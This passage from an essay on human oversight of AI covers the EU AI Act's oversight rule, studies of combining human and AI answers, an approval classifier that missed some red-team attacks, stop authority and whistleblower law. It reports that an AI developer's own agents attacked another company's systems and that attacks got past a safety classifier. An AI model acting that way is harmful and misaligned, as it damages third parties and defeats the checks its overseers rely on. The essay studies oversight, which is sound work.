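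Gaube and colleagues defend human oversight but accept that it can fail easily and can't address every risk. They propose making it one layer of protection among several, with people who can retrain or withdraw the system as well as people who correct individual outputs. Defenders can also point out that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a person who merely clicks "approve" shouldn't satisfy it. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, and a regulator may find it easier to confirm that someone has been assigned to oversee a system than to confirm that they can do so effectively.

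A different reply is that removing people would throw away useful judgement. In the study by Shi and colleagues, groups of people were right and one AI model was wrong on 12.7 per cent of questions. Always choosing the correct source would have raised accuracy from 65 to 78 per cent, but it is hard to know when to trust the people. Across 260 ways of choosing between human and AI answers, the average result was slightly worse than using the better source alone. These results are a good reason to research how to combine the two, but they give little support to a rule that simply adds a person.

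A third course, as with Anthropic's classifier, is for software to handle routine approvals while people keep the decisions that matter most. This would partly meet Green's demand for evidence, although the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, the seller. Even after improvements, the classifier missed 7 per cent of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research devised against it, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

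### Authority to stop, and protection for those who object

Someone who notices a problem needs the authority to stop the work. The cockpit rule that either pilot can call for a go-around is a reasonable model, though only an analogy. It has an exception, because stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can itself cause damage. Developers seem to recognise this. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, in more than half of the answers developers asked for agents with firm limits, visible actions or changes that people could undo.

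The power to stop an AI agent helps only once someone recognises the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably been responsible on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

An engineer who sees a danger may have to challenge an employer that wants to release a product. Rank and fear again make it hard to speak up, because the people who need to hear the warning can affect the engineer's pay and career. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit-agreement terms that had threatened departing staff with losing their shares if they criticised the company. Soon afterwards, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for anonymous ways to raise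 concerns and a promise not to retaliate.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires some of this. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

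A ban on retaliation makes speaking up less risky but, as in the hospital surveys, staff who expect nothing to be done about a concern may still keep quiet. The monthly updates could help, since a company that must keep reporting on a concern can't simply ignore it. But California's definition of a protected employee is narrow, so a contractor who reads agents' logs all day might be the first to notice something wrong and have no protection under this law for saying so.
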